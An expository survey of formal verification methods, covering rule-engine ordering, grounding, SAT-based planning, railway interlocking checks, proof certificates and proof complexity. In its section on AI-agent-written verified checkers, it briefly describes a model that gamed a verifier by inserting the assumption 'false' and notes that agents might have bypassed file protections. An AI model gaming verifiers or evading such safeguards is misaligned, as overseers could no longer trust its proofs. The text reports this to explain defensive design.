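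In CLIPS, several rules are often ready to fire at once. CLIPS generally gives precedence to rules with a higher priority number and rules that new facts have just enabled, but it does not specify the order among equally ranked rules. Rushby and Crow judged that modelling this choice exactly would mean modelling the core of the CLIPS inference engine, so they left the choice open. That way, any proof would hold whichever rule fired first.

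Their attempt to verify the prototype failed because its behaviour depended on subtle details of how one implementation of CLIPS made the choice. A new release of CLIPS could therefore have changed what the prototype did without anybody editing a rule. I think this is a useful result, since a test on the original implementation could easily have missed the dependence.

Rule order can also affect the final result. The IBM researchers formulated the question of whether it does, but did not settle it. Rushby and Crow give a small example with four rules.

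- Replace A with B.
- Replace A with C.
- Replace B with D.
- Replace C with D, unless E is present.

If the memory contains only A, the rules always end with D. If it contains A and E, they may end with D and E or get stuck with C and E. The standard test for this kind of fault compares rules that can use the same fact. Here it compares the first two rules and misses the problem because B and C can both become D. Rushby and Crow concluded that a reliable check might have to consider the whole finite set of facts that can occur in the memory.

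### Searches that never end

A SAT solver will always stop if it has enough time and memory, but a first-order prover may never stop. Suppose door a in a building is locked, and whenever a door is locked, the next door along is locked too. The safety property is that door b is locked. If we write P for "locked" and f for "the next door after", we get three clauses.

1. P(a)
2. not-P(x) or P(f(x))
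3. not-P(b)

Resolving clause 1 with clause 2 gives P(f(a)). Resolving this with clause 2 gives P(f(f(a))), and so on forever. None of these facts contradicts clause 3, because unification can't match b with a or with any expression that starts with f. The property does not follow from the rules, since door b might, for instance, be in another corridor and stand open. But unrestricted resolution keeps deriving new facts and never reports this counterexample.

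Working backwards from the negated property would solve this particular problem, because the prover would find that nothing resolves with "not-P(b)" and stop immediately. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide every problem in first-order logic, so every strategy that finds all refutations must run forever on some satisfiable sets of clauses. Logicians call first-order logic semi-decidable because a program can eventually confirm that any unsatisfiable set is unsatisfiable but can't always confirm that a satisfiable set is satisfiable.

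Resolution eventually proves any safety property that follows from the axioms, but nobody can say in advance how long this will take. If a property is violated, the prover may never find a counterexample. An engineer whose prover has been running for a week therefore can't tell whether the property is false or the proof is just long.

The guarantee is weaker still for properties that need induction. Rules with function symbols can imitate any computer program. If a prover could eventually prove every true statement of the form "this program never halts", we could run the prover and the program side by side and always find out whether the program halts. Turing showed that this is impossible. So for some rule systems, a bad state is unreachable but the prover will never prove it.

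Function symbols can also enter a formula without the engineer writing any. "Every pump has a backup" means that a backup exists for each pump x, and the usual translation into clauses names it backup(x). The prover can then form backup(backup(x)) and longer names without limit, even if the plant has only ten pumps.

### Replacing variables with objects

When there are only ten pumps, an engineer can avoid the problem by grounding, which means replacing a rule with variables by all its instances over a set of named objects. "Every pump has a backup" becomes ten clauses, one for each pump, and each clause is an "or" over that pump's possible backups. If the list of objects is finite and no function symbol creates new ones, the result is an ordinary propositional formula, and a SAT solver can find either a refutation or a counterexample. Unlike the earlier refutation about starting pumps, this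 proof covers only the objects on the list, so an eleventh pump requires a new grounding and a new proof.

Grounding can produce large formulas. A rule with k variables over n objects has nᵏ instances, so a rule with three variables over 1,000 objects has a billion. At three literals per instance and four bytes per literal, the instances of this one rule would take up 12 gigabytes.

Often, most of these instances are irrelevant. If the rule concerns a pump, a tank and an operator, and the 1,000 objects include 50 pumps, 20 tanks and 10 operators, only 10,000 instances matter. A grounder, the program that does the translation, can skip the others if the rule has guards, which are conditions it can check against known facts before the solver starts. Modern grounders use many such shortcuts, which makes their code complicated and hard to verify.

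### Certifying the grounder

A mistake in the grounder can make a correct SAT proof useless. Suppose the negated safety property says that at least one of 1,000 pumps is both running and stopped, and a bug makes the grounder leave out the last pump. The solver may refute the formula for the other 999, and an independent checker may confirm every step of the refutation, yet pump 1,000 could still be unsafe. The certificate covers only the clauses that the solver received. (Leaving out an instance of a rule does less harm, because it can only cause a false alarm.)

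Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, call this a "trust gap" between the user's specification and the solver's input. They note that two leading systems, clingo and IDP-Z3, produce no certificates for their grounding. Their grounder, GroundFOX, records each step of the translation. A separate program, CheckFOX, repeats the steps and compares the result with GroundFOX's clauses.

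One example has three objects, numbered 1 to 3. The formula means that for every x with property P, either R(x) holds or Q(y) holds for some y. The known facts are that P holds for 2 and 3, and Q holds only for 2. GroundFOX first creates instances for x = 2 and x = 3, skipping 1 because it fails the guard P(x), and splits them into two formulas. It then expands "Q(y) for some y" into "Q(1) or Q(2) or Q(3)" and looks up each fact. Since Q(2) is true, both formulas are true, and GroundFOX deletes them, which leaves nothing for the solver to do. Every step in the certificate names the rewriting rule and the exact part of the formula that it changes, so CheckFOX doesn't need to search.

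The researchers tested the programs on 515 instances from eight problem sets, including graph colouring and stable marriage, with a limit of one hour and 8 GiB of memory for each run. GroundFOX grounded 505 of them. It was slower than clingo's grounder on every benchmark and slower than IDP-Z3 on about half, but it hit the time or memory limits less often than either. Recording the proof added little to the running time, and checking it usually increased the time by a factor of two or three.

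The checker, CheckFOX, ran out of memory on 66 of the 505 successful groundings and out of time on three, so it could check the other 436. Certificates ranged from a few hundred lines to several million. The problem set on Ramsey numbers produced especially long ones because its rules had several nested variables and no guards.

The tests used combinatorial problems rather than safety properties of AI components, and the researchers chose only problems they could express without auxiliary predicates. They translated the existing encodings into GroundFOX's input language themselves, and the certificate doesn't cover this translation. They argue informally that each rewriting rule preserves the meaning of the formula, and leave a formally verified checker for future work. For now, users have to trust CheckFOX's code, which is much simpler than a modern grounder.

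## A SAT-encoded planner and the states it can never reach

A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. People usually describe the actions in general terms, such as "move x from y to z", and then ground them. Classical planning, the simplest form, has one starting state, and every action has a predictable effect.

In 1992, Henry Kautz and Bart Selman suggested leaving the search to a SAT solver. In *Deconstructing Planning as Satisfiability*, Kautz recalls that the idea began as a way of generating interesting SAT problems and did not look practical for planning. But in 1996, their planner Satplan proved competitive with other planners of the time.

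An engineer can use the same method to look for accidents by making the "goal" a bad state, such as a robot standing in a forbidden area. A plan is then a way of causing the accident. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no sequence of the listed actions of the given length causes it, so the result holds whichever plan the planner chooses.

### Writing a plan as clauses

The encoding fixes a number of steps, k. Each fact gets a variable for every time from 0 to k, and each action gets one for every step. For example, a robot starts in cell 0 of a corridor with cells 0 to 3. At each step it can move one cell to the right or wait, and cell 3 is forbidden. The variable "at2@1" means that the robot is in cell 2 at time 1, and "go2@1" means that it then moves from cell 2 to cell 3. The formula has four groups of clauses.

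- Start: "at0@0", "not-at1@0", "not-at2@0" and "not-at3@0".
- Actions: each action needs its preconditions and brings about its effects. For go2@1, the clauses are "not-go2@1 or at2@1", "not-go2@1 or at3@2" and "not-go2@1 or not-at2@2".
- No change without an action: "not-at3@2 or at3@1 or go2@1" allows the robot to be in cell 3 at time 2 only if it was already there or has just moved there. Similar clauses cover facts that become false.
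- Goal: "at3@k".

Without the third group, the solver could satisfy the formula by making the robot appear in cell 3 from nowhere, and every check would end in a false alarm.

When k is 2, resolution derives "at3@1 or go2@1" from "at3@2" and the no-change clause. The robot must be in cell 2 to leave it, so this becomes "at3@1 or at2@1". The same reasoning one step earlier replaces "at3@1" with "at3@0 or at2@0", and "at2@1" with "at2@0 or at1@0". The start clauses contradict all of these time-0 literals, so resolution derives the empty clause. The formulas for k = 0 and k = 1 are also unsatisfiable. But the formula for k = 3 has a satisfying assignment in which go0@0, go1@1 and go2@2 are true, and these three moves are a plan for entering the forbidden cell.

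The same construction works for any component with a transition formula. If s₀, s₁ and so on stand for the state variables at successive times, the unrolled formula is

Start(s₀) and Step(s₀, s₁) and ... and Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and Bad(sₖ)

*Planning and SAT* (Rintanen, 2021) gives the theorem that this formula is satisfiable exactly when some sequence of k actions leads from the start to the bad state. Engineers use the same method to check hardware and software designs, and call it bounded model checking. Researchers proposed it soon after Kautz and Selman's work became widely known.

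Refuting the formula proves safety only for a bounded number of steps. The robot, for example, is safe for two steps but not for three. If a component can't wait, the formula for k steps doesn't cover shorter runs either. The engineer must then refute the formula for every length up to k, or replace its last part with "Bad(s₀) or ... or Bad(sₖ)".

Many encodings let several actions happen in the same step, which makes the formula smaller because it needs fewer steps. A fifth group of clauses then forbids pairs of actions that interfere, where one makes false a fact that the other needs. Planners often add clauses that rule out states that can never occur, such as the robot being in two cells at once. Rintanen reports that these clauses can greatly speed up the solver. If one of them is wrong, though, the planner can miss valid plans.

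### The plans that Madagascar missed

For *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023) wrote an encoder and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that Peltier used for resolution. They split the translation into four steps, as the builders of verified compilers do, and proved each step separately. The first three steps turn a grounded planning problem into one with many-valued variables, then into one with yes/no variables, then into a logical formula. The last step writes the formula as the numbered clauses that SAT solvers read.

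They proved that every satisfying assignment decodes into a plan that works, and that every plan of at most h steps has a satisfying assignment in the formula for h steps. A safety proof relies on the second theorem, because if the encoder could omit a plan, an unsatisfiable formula would not show that the bad state is unreachable.

The encoder has about 1,200 lines of code, and its proof has about 17,500. The encoder does not handle actions with conditional effects, such as a switch that turns a lamp on if it is off and off if it is on. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes a theorem that the encoder returns an error only for such actions, for inconsistent preconditions or for a badly formed problem. When the solver finds a formula unsatisfiable, a verified checker examines its certificate, so a bug in the solver can't lead to a false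 result.

Abdulaziz and Kurz tested the encoder on 26 families of problems from planning competitions. They used limits of 2 to 100 steps, along with computed bounds on plan length, and gave the solver Kissat half an hour and 8 GB of memory for each problem. Going by their totals, Kissat found plans for about 4,000 of the encoder's formulas and refuted about 4,000 more, over half of them from a single family. With formulas from Madagascar, a leading SAT-based planner, the figures were about 6,000 each. The verified encoder often ran out of memory because it builds the whole formula before writing any of it. When the encoder did finish, Kissat usually solved its formula faster than Madagascar's, but the total time including encoding was longer.

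The comparison also exposed a fault in Madagascar. For at least 24 problems in two families, Rovers and PARCPrinter, it produced an unsatisfiable formula even though a plan within the step limit existed. It had added clauses forbidding certain pairs of actions in the same step, even though the actions did not interfere with each other.

A fault like this could hide an accident. Suppose robots A and B stand on opposite sides of a junction and the bad state is that both are in it. Each can enter in one step, and neither move prevents the other. If the encoder wrongly adds "not-enterA@0 or not-enterB@0", the formula for one step becomes unsatisfiable, and the engineer concludes that the robots can't collide in one step. The verified checker would accept the refutation because the mistake is in the formula, as with the grounder that left out a pump. With a limit of two steps, the solver would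 find the collision, since B could enter after A.

Running two independent encoders on the same problem and comparing their answers is an easy way to look for such faults. It won't catch a mistake in the problem description, because both encoders start from the same description. Users of the verified encoder also have to trust the code that reads and writes its files. If they start from PDDL, the usual language for planning problems, they have to trust a grounder as well.

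### Safety for runs of any length

Now suppose the engineer blocks the move out of cell 2 by adding the clause "not-go2" for every step. The unrolled formula becomes unsatisfiable for three, four or a hundred steps, but each refutation covers only plans of that length.

An inductive invariant covers every length at once. This is a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For the robot, "the cell is at most 2" is such a statement. It holds at the start because the robot is in cell 0. To show that a step preserves it, we assume that the robot is not in cell 3 now but is there after the step. Writing at3′ for the fact after the step, the relevant clauses are

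1. not-at3
2. at3′
3. not-at3′ or at3 or go2
4. not-go2

Resolving clauses 2 and 3 gives "at3 or go2". Resolving this with clauses 1 and 4 gives the empty clause. The proof uses only one copy of the transition formula, so it is usually much smaller than a formula unrolled for a hundred steps, and it does not refer to the time.

Induction can fail even when the property is true. If we add a cell 4 beyond cell 3, with moves in both directions between the two, the robot still can't pass cell 2, so it never enters cell 3. But "the robot is not in cell 3" is no longer an inductive invariant, because it holds in cell 4 and one step from there leads to cell 3. The solver reports this step as a counterexample although the robot can never be in cell 4. The stronger statement "the cell is at most 2" also rules out cell 4 and is still inductive. In a large system, finding a strong enough statement can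 be the hardest part of the proof.

K-induction often succeeds without a new statement. It assumes that k states in a row are safe, rather than just one. The base formula is satisfiable if a run from the start can reach a bad state at one of the times 0 to k−1. The step formula is satisfiable if k different safe states in a row can lead to a bad one. If the solver finds both unsatisfiable, the component is safe forever. With k = 2, the robot in the longer corridor could enter cell 3 only from cell 4, and it would have to reach cell 4 from a different safe cell. The only other cell that leads to cell 4 is cell 3, which is unsafe.

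The condition that the states differ is necessary here, because otherwise the robot could wait in cell 4 for any number of steps before moving to cell 3. This condition does not weaken the proof, because if a bad state is reachable, the shortest run to one never visits the same state twice. The base refutation means this run has at least k steps, so it ends with k different safe states followed by a bad one, which contradicts the step refutation.

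A component with finitely many states can't keep entering new ones forever. K-induction therefore eventually proves every true safety property of such a component, but k may have to be very large.

Bounded model checking can also prove a component safe for any number of steps if the bound is high enough. A completeness threshold is a number of steps such that, if the component can't reach a bad state within it, it can never reach one. Three steps are enough for the original corridor, because no run visits more than four different cells. For n yes/no variables, 2ⁿ−1 steps are always enough, but that is too many to check when n is 600. Some planning problems have much lower thresholds. The computed bounds on plan length in Abdulaziz and Kurz's tests serve as such thresholds. If a bound is correct, a refutation at that bound shows that no plan of any length exists.

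### Certificates that no plan exists

Anyone can check a plan by carrying out its actions one by one, but there is no equally simple way to check that no plan exists. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. As Abdulaziz and Kurz point out, it follows that some unsolvable planning problems have no short certificate unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which few theorists believe. (A checker that may ask random questions can do better. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, draw on a 1992 theorem that every problem in PSPACE has a short proof by dialogue, but it allows the prover unlimited computing power.)

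Individual problems may still have short certificates, and an inductive invariant is a natural choice of certificate. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) uses one to prove that no plan costs less than a given amount B. The invariant is a statement about the current state and the cost so far. The certificate contains separate proofs that the statement holds at the start, that every action preserves it, and that it rules out reaching the goal for less than B.

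In the original corridor, suppose each move costs 1 and waiting is free. The invariant "the cell number is at most the cost so far" holds at the start, where both are 0. A move adds 1 to both, and waiting changes neither. Every plan that reaches cell 3 therefore costs at least 3. The proof would be just as easy for a corridor of a thousand cells.

Planning with actions that take time and overlap needs a more complex chain of programs. In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025), a verified encoder translates the grounded problem for a model checker. The model checker extracts a certificate, which a verified certificate checker then examines. The system reports "unsolvable" only if the certificate checker accepts the certificate. According to the paper, users still have to trust the grounder, the parser, Isabelle's kernel and code generator, the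 compiler and the hardware. The researchers plan to verify the grounder.

### Railway interlockings

Signalling engineers face the same question about bad states. A railway interlocking is the controller that decides whether a signal may clear or a set of points may move. Many interlockings run programs in ladder logic, where each line, or rung, sets one yes/no variable to an and/or/not combination of others. The computer reads its inputs, works through the rungs from top to bottom, sends out the results and starts again. Each pass is one step, and it can be written as a finite set of clauses because all the variables are yes/no.

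The safety properties start out as general principles. One is that if two routes share a section of track, at most one may be set to "proceed". Grounding this over the station's track plan produces a clause for each pair of overlapping routes.

In *Verification of solid state interlocking programs*, James, Lawrence and colleagues tried several methods on a small interlocking in use on the London Underground, with about 600 variables and 350 rungs. One property they checked was that the program never orders a set of points into both of its positions at once. Induction proved this for all time in 0.71 seconds. Bounded model checking found no violation in the first 1,000 steps and then ran out of memory. Slicing, which removes the rungs that can't affect the property, extended the limit to about 2,000 steps. K-induction never finished, with or without slicing.

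The group also checked 109 properties with SCADE, a commercial tool, in under ten seconds in total. SCADE proved 54 and produced counterexamples for the other 55, all of them false alarms that the researchers eliminated by adding about 100 invariants. Some invariants were mathematical facts about the program that a solver can check, such as that two red lights always change together. Others were assumptions about the equipment, and carried the same risk as the input restrictions that IBM's experts supplied. For example, a three-way switch should never be in two positions at once, but the researchers note that wet leaves might connect two of its contacts, putting the real controller into a state that the proof excluded.

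The work continued at Siemens Mobility on a larger scale. In *Software Model Checking of Interlocking Programs*, James, Moller and Roggenbach report checking about ten interlockings with up to 12,000 rungs and 75,000 variables. The tool covers about 350 safety principles and takes about two hours per interlocking. It has found mistakes that Siemens Mobility considers impossible to detect by testing.

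However, the tool could not decide 35 to 40 percent of the properties, because induction failed and bounded model checking found no violation within a practical number of steps. A later student project at Swansea University tried IC3, an algorithm that builds up an invariant from many small induction proofs, and it decided each property in less than a second. Bryant, Setzer and colleagues have since built a verified checker for the solver's proofs, aiming to certify the tools at Safety Integrity Level 4, the strictest level for railway equipment.

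Some of the principles also depend on the neighbouring interlocking, which controls the track beyond the boundary. The Siemens tool lets engineers add an assumption about the neighbour as an extra formula and run the check with or without it.

Bounded checks of interlockings can be hard even for current solvers. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes solvers specialised for particular families of formulas. Two bounded railway problems were set aside for validation, and neither the specialised solvers nor the general-purpose solver they were derived from could solve either one.

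SafeCap, a tool for British interlockings, relies on induction alone, though it uses its own symbolic prover instead of a SAT solver. Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2021) write in *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* that an interlocking may have about 2²⁰⁰⁰ potentially reachable states but only around 10,000 possible state updates. Checking some 50 invariants against each update takes about 500,000 small proofs, and this number grows in proportion to the system's size. SafeCap had checked 26 interlockings, 20 in live commercial projects and six in trials. In the trials, it consistently found known errors within minutes, where manual checking or testing would have taken weeks.

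SafeCap's proofs concern signalling principles, and no proof about the program alone could guarantee that trains never collide. Drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and pass a red signal, and operators deliberately let trains couple together or share a platform. Signalling engineers therefore design the principles to keep the remaining risk acceptable, for example by leaving a stretch of clear track beyond each red signal. Some of the violations SafeCap reported were intentional exceptions. Others could not occur in practice, but only because of data elsewhere in the program that a later designer might change.

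Each of these proofs covers one station, so a new track layout needs a new proof. *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (2024) describes an attempt to prove the general logic before an engineer configures it for a station. The researchers had first tried to check the configured code, but the models were too large. They now write the logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and use templates and a model checker to help find the invariants. A successful proof would apply to every station, just as the refutation for the pumps covered any number of them.

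## Checking a solver's proof, and how long it can get

When a solver answers "satisfiable", it also prints a satisfying assignment, which anyone can check by finding a true literal in every clause. "Unsatisfiable" means that no assignment satisfies the formula, so there is none to inspect. A solver that skipped some cases because of a bug prints the same answer as one that covered them all.

In a safety check, a wrong "satisfiable" answer does little harm because testing the supposed counterexample reveals the error, but a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer is a false proof of safety. Solvers can guard against this by writing an unsatisfiability certificate for another program to check.

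### Certificates and hints

A certificate could list every resolution step. Wetzler, Heule and Hunt point out in *Mechanical Verification of SAT Refutations with Extended Resolution* that such records are easy to check but tend to be enormous. They can also be hard to produce, because the solver has to work out which clauses to resolve and in what order. Most solvers therefore list only the clauses they learned, and the checker confirms that each one follows.

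The checker usually tests each new clause by reverse unit propagation (RUP). It assumes that all literals of the new clause are false and applies unit propagation to the clauses it already has. If one of those clauses becomes false, no assignment can satisfy them all and falsify the new clause, so the new clause follows from them. Clauses that a solver learns from conflicts pass this test because the solver found them by propagating to a conflict. The last clause in the certificate is the empty clause.

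With RUP alone, the checker has to find the clauses that propagate, possibly among millions. The LRAT format adds hints that name these clauses in the right order. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives an example with four clauses that together exclude every combination of x and y.

1. x or y
2. x or not-y
3. not-x or y
4. not-x or not-y

The certificate has two steps.

5. x (hint: 1, 2)
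6. the empty clause (hint: 5, 3, 4)

To check step 5, we assume not-x. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x follows. Step 6 is the empty clause, which has no literals, so we don't need an assumption. Clause 5 forces x, clause 3 forces y, and clause 4 is then false. The checker looks up only the clauses in the hints and never searches. If the hint for step 5 were "1, 3", clause 3 would be true under the assumption, and the checker would reject the step. A bad hint can therefore make the checker reject a correct proof, but not accept an incorrect one.

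DRAT is an older format without hints. It has deletion steps, which make the checker drop clauses that the solver has discarded. It also allows clauses that do not follow from the formula, which solvers add when they simplify it. For example, if a formula consists of the clauses "a or b", "b or c" and "not-b or not-c", a solver might add "not-a or c". The new clause does not follow, because making a and b true and c false satisfies the three original clauses but not the new one.

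Adding the new clause is still harmless. If an assignment satisfies the original clauses but not the new one, then a is true and c is false, and we can repair the assignment by making a false. The only original clause this could falsify is "a or b", but b must be true because c is false and "b or c" holds. The new clause therefore removes some solutions but never all of them, so a refutation that uses it is still valid.

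The general test is RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology). The checker picks a literal of the new clause, resolves the clause with every clause that contains the opposite literal, and confirms that each result passes the RUP test. In the example, the only result is "b or c", which is already in the formula. LRAT also allows these steps, with hints.

### Verifying the solver or the checker

A checker is also a program and may have bugs. One response is to prove the solver correct instead of checking certificates. Marić and Janičić (2011), in *Formalization of Abstract State Transition Systems for SAT*, argue for this because, for every formula, writing a certificate slows the solver, storing it can take gigabytes, and checking it takes more time. They used Isabelle/HOL to prove that a series of abstract solvers always stop with the right answer. The most advanced ones include clause learning,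 restarts and the deletion of learned clauses. The abstract solvers are mathematical models that can't be run, so a real solver still needs a proof that its code follows the model.

Wetzler and colleagues object to verifying the solver itself because solvers change constantly and each new implementation needs a new proof. Verified solvers are also hard to make fast, and the one by Dijkstra and Ahrens is far simpler than those in industrial use. Wetzler's group instead used the theorem prover ACL2 to verify a small checker for RAT proofs. A single checker works for every solver that writes proofs in its format, however complicated the solver.

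For safety proofs, I think the second approach is clearly better, because an engineer usually wants the fastest available solver and can check the few certificates that matter. Neither approach protects against a wrong encoding, such as the one that made Madagascar miss plans.

### Checkers written by AI agents

Verifying even a small checker used to take experts a lot of work. For his November 2026 preprint, Tobias Philipp of the German company secunet Security Networks had AI agents do it. The agents, mostly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, wrote every definition, proof and line of code. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

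Part of the motivation was that AI agents now write programs and try to get them verified. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, translates a program and its specification into queries for the SMT solver z3. It accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query. An agent rewarded for passing Verus could therefore pass by exploiting a bug in z3. Philipp cites an earlier project in which a model learned to insert the assumption "false", from which anything follows.

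For each certificate format, the agents first wrote a theory in Isabelle/HOL. It defines what the formulas mean and which steps the checker may accept, and it proves that a formula with an accepted certificate is unsatisfiable. Isabelle then generated a slow reference checker from the theory. Other agents wrote a fast checker in Rust and verified it with Verus against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle definitions. In most cases, a false certificate would have to pass both checkers to be accepted.

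The specifications were frozen after review, and software blocked the agents writing the checkers from editing the specifications. A separate agent reran all the tests from a clean start, because Philipp did not accept an agent's evidence about its own work.

The agents also extended z3 to write certificates. These combine clause steps like those in LRAT with steps for theories such as arithmetic. Suppose z3 reports that "x + y ≥ 5", "x ≤ 2" and "y ≤ 2" contradict each other. The certificate gives a multiplier for each inequality, here 1 for all three, and the checker adds them up to get 5 ≤ 4. If z3 can't justify a step, it marks the step as a hole, which the checker always rejects.

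This left a circular dependency, because Verus had relied on z3 to verify the fast checkers. Philipp therefore ran the checkers on z3's answers about the checkers themselves. They certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710, and a separate chain for bit-level arithmetic, which has only one checker, certified the other 16. Another program confirmed that the last stage of Verus's translation had produced the right queries. All this took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as Verus itself took.

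The third kind of certificate was for answer-set programming, a rule language in which every true fact in a solution must follow from the rules without circular support. Philipp's agents modified the solver clingo to write proofs that a program has no solution or that a solution is optimal. In 322 of 16,015 runs, clingo wrote no proof because the settings were unsupported, and another 31 runs produced no valid proof. Both checkers accepted the proofs from the remaining 15,662 runs, including proofs for ordinary solutions.

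These totals are weak evidence of how the method would do on other people's programs. The three checkers account for 3,533 of the 3,726 queries. Of the other 17 packages, nine came from an earlier tutorial of Philipp's, and an agent wrote eight to explore Verus's features before designing the certificate format. The answer-set programs came from benchmark families the agents had used as an acceptance test during development. Philipp acknowledges this. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and its timings come from one busy laptop.

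The SAT results came from a broader set of tests. The LRAT checkers accepted all 206 proofs in a 21-gigabyte collection, including proofs for formulas from a public database. On a single thread, the fast checker was as fast as the fastest unverified checker.

### Bugs in solvers and checkers

The most persuasive results are the bugs the project found in other people's software, because Philipp gives a small example of each that anyone can run. Three were in proof checkers. The widely used checker drat-trim reads a number with a leading zero in base eight, so it takes "-010" to mean -8 instead of -10. Given the clauses "variable 8" and "not variable 10", with the second written as "-010", it wrongly accepts a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Its companion, lrat-check, accepts an empty clause with no hints, so it accepts a proof that any formula is unsatisfiable. Somebody had already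 reported that bug. A third checker, lrat-trim, mishandles clauses that contain both a variable and its negation.

Several solvers also reported "unsatisfiable" for satisfiable problems. With its default settings, z3 did this for a simple statement about finite sets. Clasp, the solver inside clingo, did it for a program with two solutions, and in another case it reported a suboptimal solution as optimal. The clasp bug affects only programs that bypass clingo's usual grounder. Boolector and an older version of Bitwuzla, two solvers for bit-level arithmetic, misread nested definitions.

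The SMT solver Sundance had a different fault. Philipp gave it a script that temporarily assumes x = 1, withdraws that assumption and then assumes x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, answered "unsatisfiable" and produced a correct proof that x can't be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepted the proof because it was valid, though for a different problem from the one in the script. A checker can catch this error only if it reads the original problem itself, as Philipp's SMT checkers do.

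Philipp reported most of the bugs on 18 November 2026. Within three days, the clasp maintainers had fixed both bugs in clasp, and the z3 maintainers had closed all three of their reports, two with a fix. No one had yet answered the drat-trim report.

### What users still have to trust

Philipp publishes a list of everything his results still depend on, including Isabelle's kernel and code generator, several compilers, the grounder for answer-set programs, and the part of Verus that reads Rust. That part of Verus has three known bugs that let false statements pass, though Philipp argues that they don't affect his checkers.

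The list also includes the code that prints the verdict. In one test, the LRAT checker still passed verification after two exit calls were swapped, even though it then printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. It passed because the proof covered the checking but not the printing. The agents then extended the proof to cover the exit calls, but the few lines that print the verdict remain trusted.

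Parsers, the programs that read input files, are another weak point. No human read the trusted ones. Most have a second version to compare against, but the parser for bit-level and floating-point queries does not. The agents' original tests missed 15 of 18 mistakes deliberately planted in that parser. Three of those 15 could have led to false proofs, for instance by confusing "greater than" with "greater than or equal". The agents added 101 tests, which catch all 18.

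Reviewers also found a specially written symbol that two trusted programs read differently. As a result, the system certified a false query while the agents' own validator reported complete success.

The specifications matter most, and no program can confirm that they match what people intend. They take up about 2,500 lines of Isabelle, and the Verus copy is about as long. The LRAT specification requires only that a formula be unsatisfiable if the checker accepts a certificate for it. A checker that rejected every certificate would be safe and would meet this specification, but it would be useless. The human and separate agents reviewed the specifications, but all the agents used models from one family and may miss the same errors. The software that protected the frozen files also ran under the agents' own user account, so an agent that tried to bypass it might have succeeded.

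### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

The largest proof in Philipp's tests was 4.6 gigabytes. Some short formulas have no resolution proof small enough for any computer to store. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, that 11 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 10. An engineer could meet the same problem when trying to prove that 11 robots can never all be charging at once in 10 single-robot bays.

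The formula encodes the claim that 11 pigeons fit into 10 holes with no two sharing a hole. It has 110 variables, one for each combination of pigeon and hole. Eleven clauses, one per pigeon, require that pigeon to be in at least one hole. Another 550 clauses, one for each hole and each of the 55 pairs of pigeons, prevent that pair from sharing that hole, bringing the total to 561.

Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially. With n holes and n+1 pigeons, every refutation has at least 2ᶜⁿ clauses for some constant c > 0. Beyersdorff (2026), in *Introduction to Proof Complexity*, explains a simpler case with a game. Playing it amounts to following a solver that splits on variables but learns no clauses.

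Suppose the solver tests whether a certain pigeon is in a certain hole. If the hole already has another pigeon, we follow only the answer "no". Otherwise we follow both answers, and the search splits in two. No hole ever gets two pigeons on these branches, so a branch can end only when some pigeon has been ruled out of all n holes. For each hole, there was a split either when that pigeon was ruled out or when another pigeon was placed there earlier. Every branch therefore has at least n splits, so there are at least 2ⁿ branches. That is 1,024 for ten holes and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

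Clause learning lets a solver reuse work from one branch in another, so the general theorem needs a different argument. Modern versions of that argument use only assignments that leave one pigeon out and give each of the others its own hole. All the holes are then full, so "pigeon k is not in hole h" means one of the other pigeons is in h. We can therefore rewrite every clause in the proof as a list of placements, at least one of which must hold.

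Let the count of a clause in the proof be the smallest number of "this pigeon has a hole" clauses needed to imply it. An original clause has a count of at most one, and the empty clause has a count of n+1. A resolution step produces a clause whose count is at most the sum of its two premises' counts, so some clause C in the proof must have a count between a third and two thirds of the number of pigeons.

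Let i be one of the pigeons that C needs. Some assignment leaves i out and makes C false, since otherwise C wouldn't need i. Choose any pigeon k that C does not need, give its hole to i, and leave k out instead. Every pigeon that C needs now has a hole, so C must be true. The only new placement is i in k's old hole, so C must list it. This works for every such i and k, so C lists at least two ninths of all possible placements.

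If a proof had only a few clauses this long, some single placement would appear in a sizeable fraction of them. Fixing that placement makes those clauses true, so they can be removed, leaving a proof for one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole. Repeating this a few times would remove all the long clauses while many pigeons remained. But any proof for that many pigeons must contain a long clause, so the original proof must have had exponentially many of them.

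### Proofs that count

A person would prove the principle by counting, and the cutting planes proof system can do the same. It treats true as 1 and false as 0 and writes each clause as an inequality. "a or b" becomes a + b ≥ 1, and "not-a or not-b" becomes a + b ≤ 1. We can add inequalities, multiply them by positive whole numbers, and divide them. After dividing, we can round the constant because the variables are whole numbers.

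For three pigeons and one hole, let a, b and c each be 1 if that pigeon is in the hole and 0 if not. The clauses give a + b ≤ 1, a + c ≤ 1 and b + c ≤ 1. Adding these gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 gives a + b + c ≤ 1.5, and we can round the right-hand side down to 1. We can include the other pigeons one at a time in a similar way. Given the inequality that at most one of the first k pigeons is in the hole, we multiply it by k−1, add the k inequalities that pair the next pigeon with each of them, and divide by k. The right-hand side is then (2k−1)/k, which again rounds down to 1.

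Nine such steps for each hole, 90 in total, show that every hole has at most one of the 11 pigeons. Summing over the holes gives at most 10 placements, but summing over the pigeons gives at least 11, which is a contradiction. The length of the proof grows only polynomially with the number of holes.

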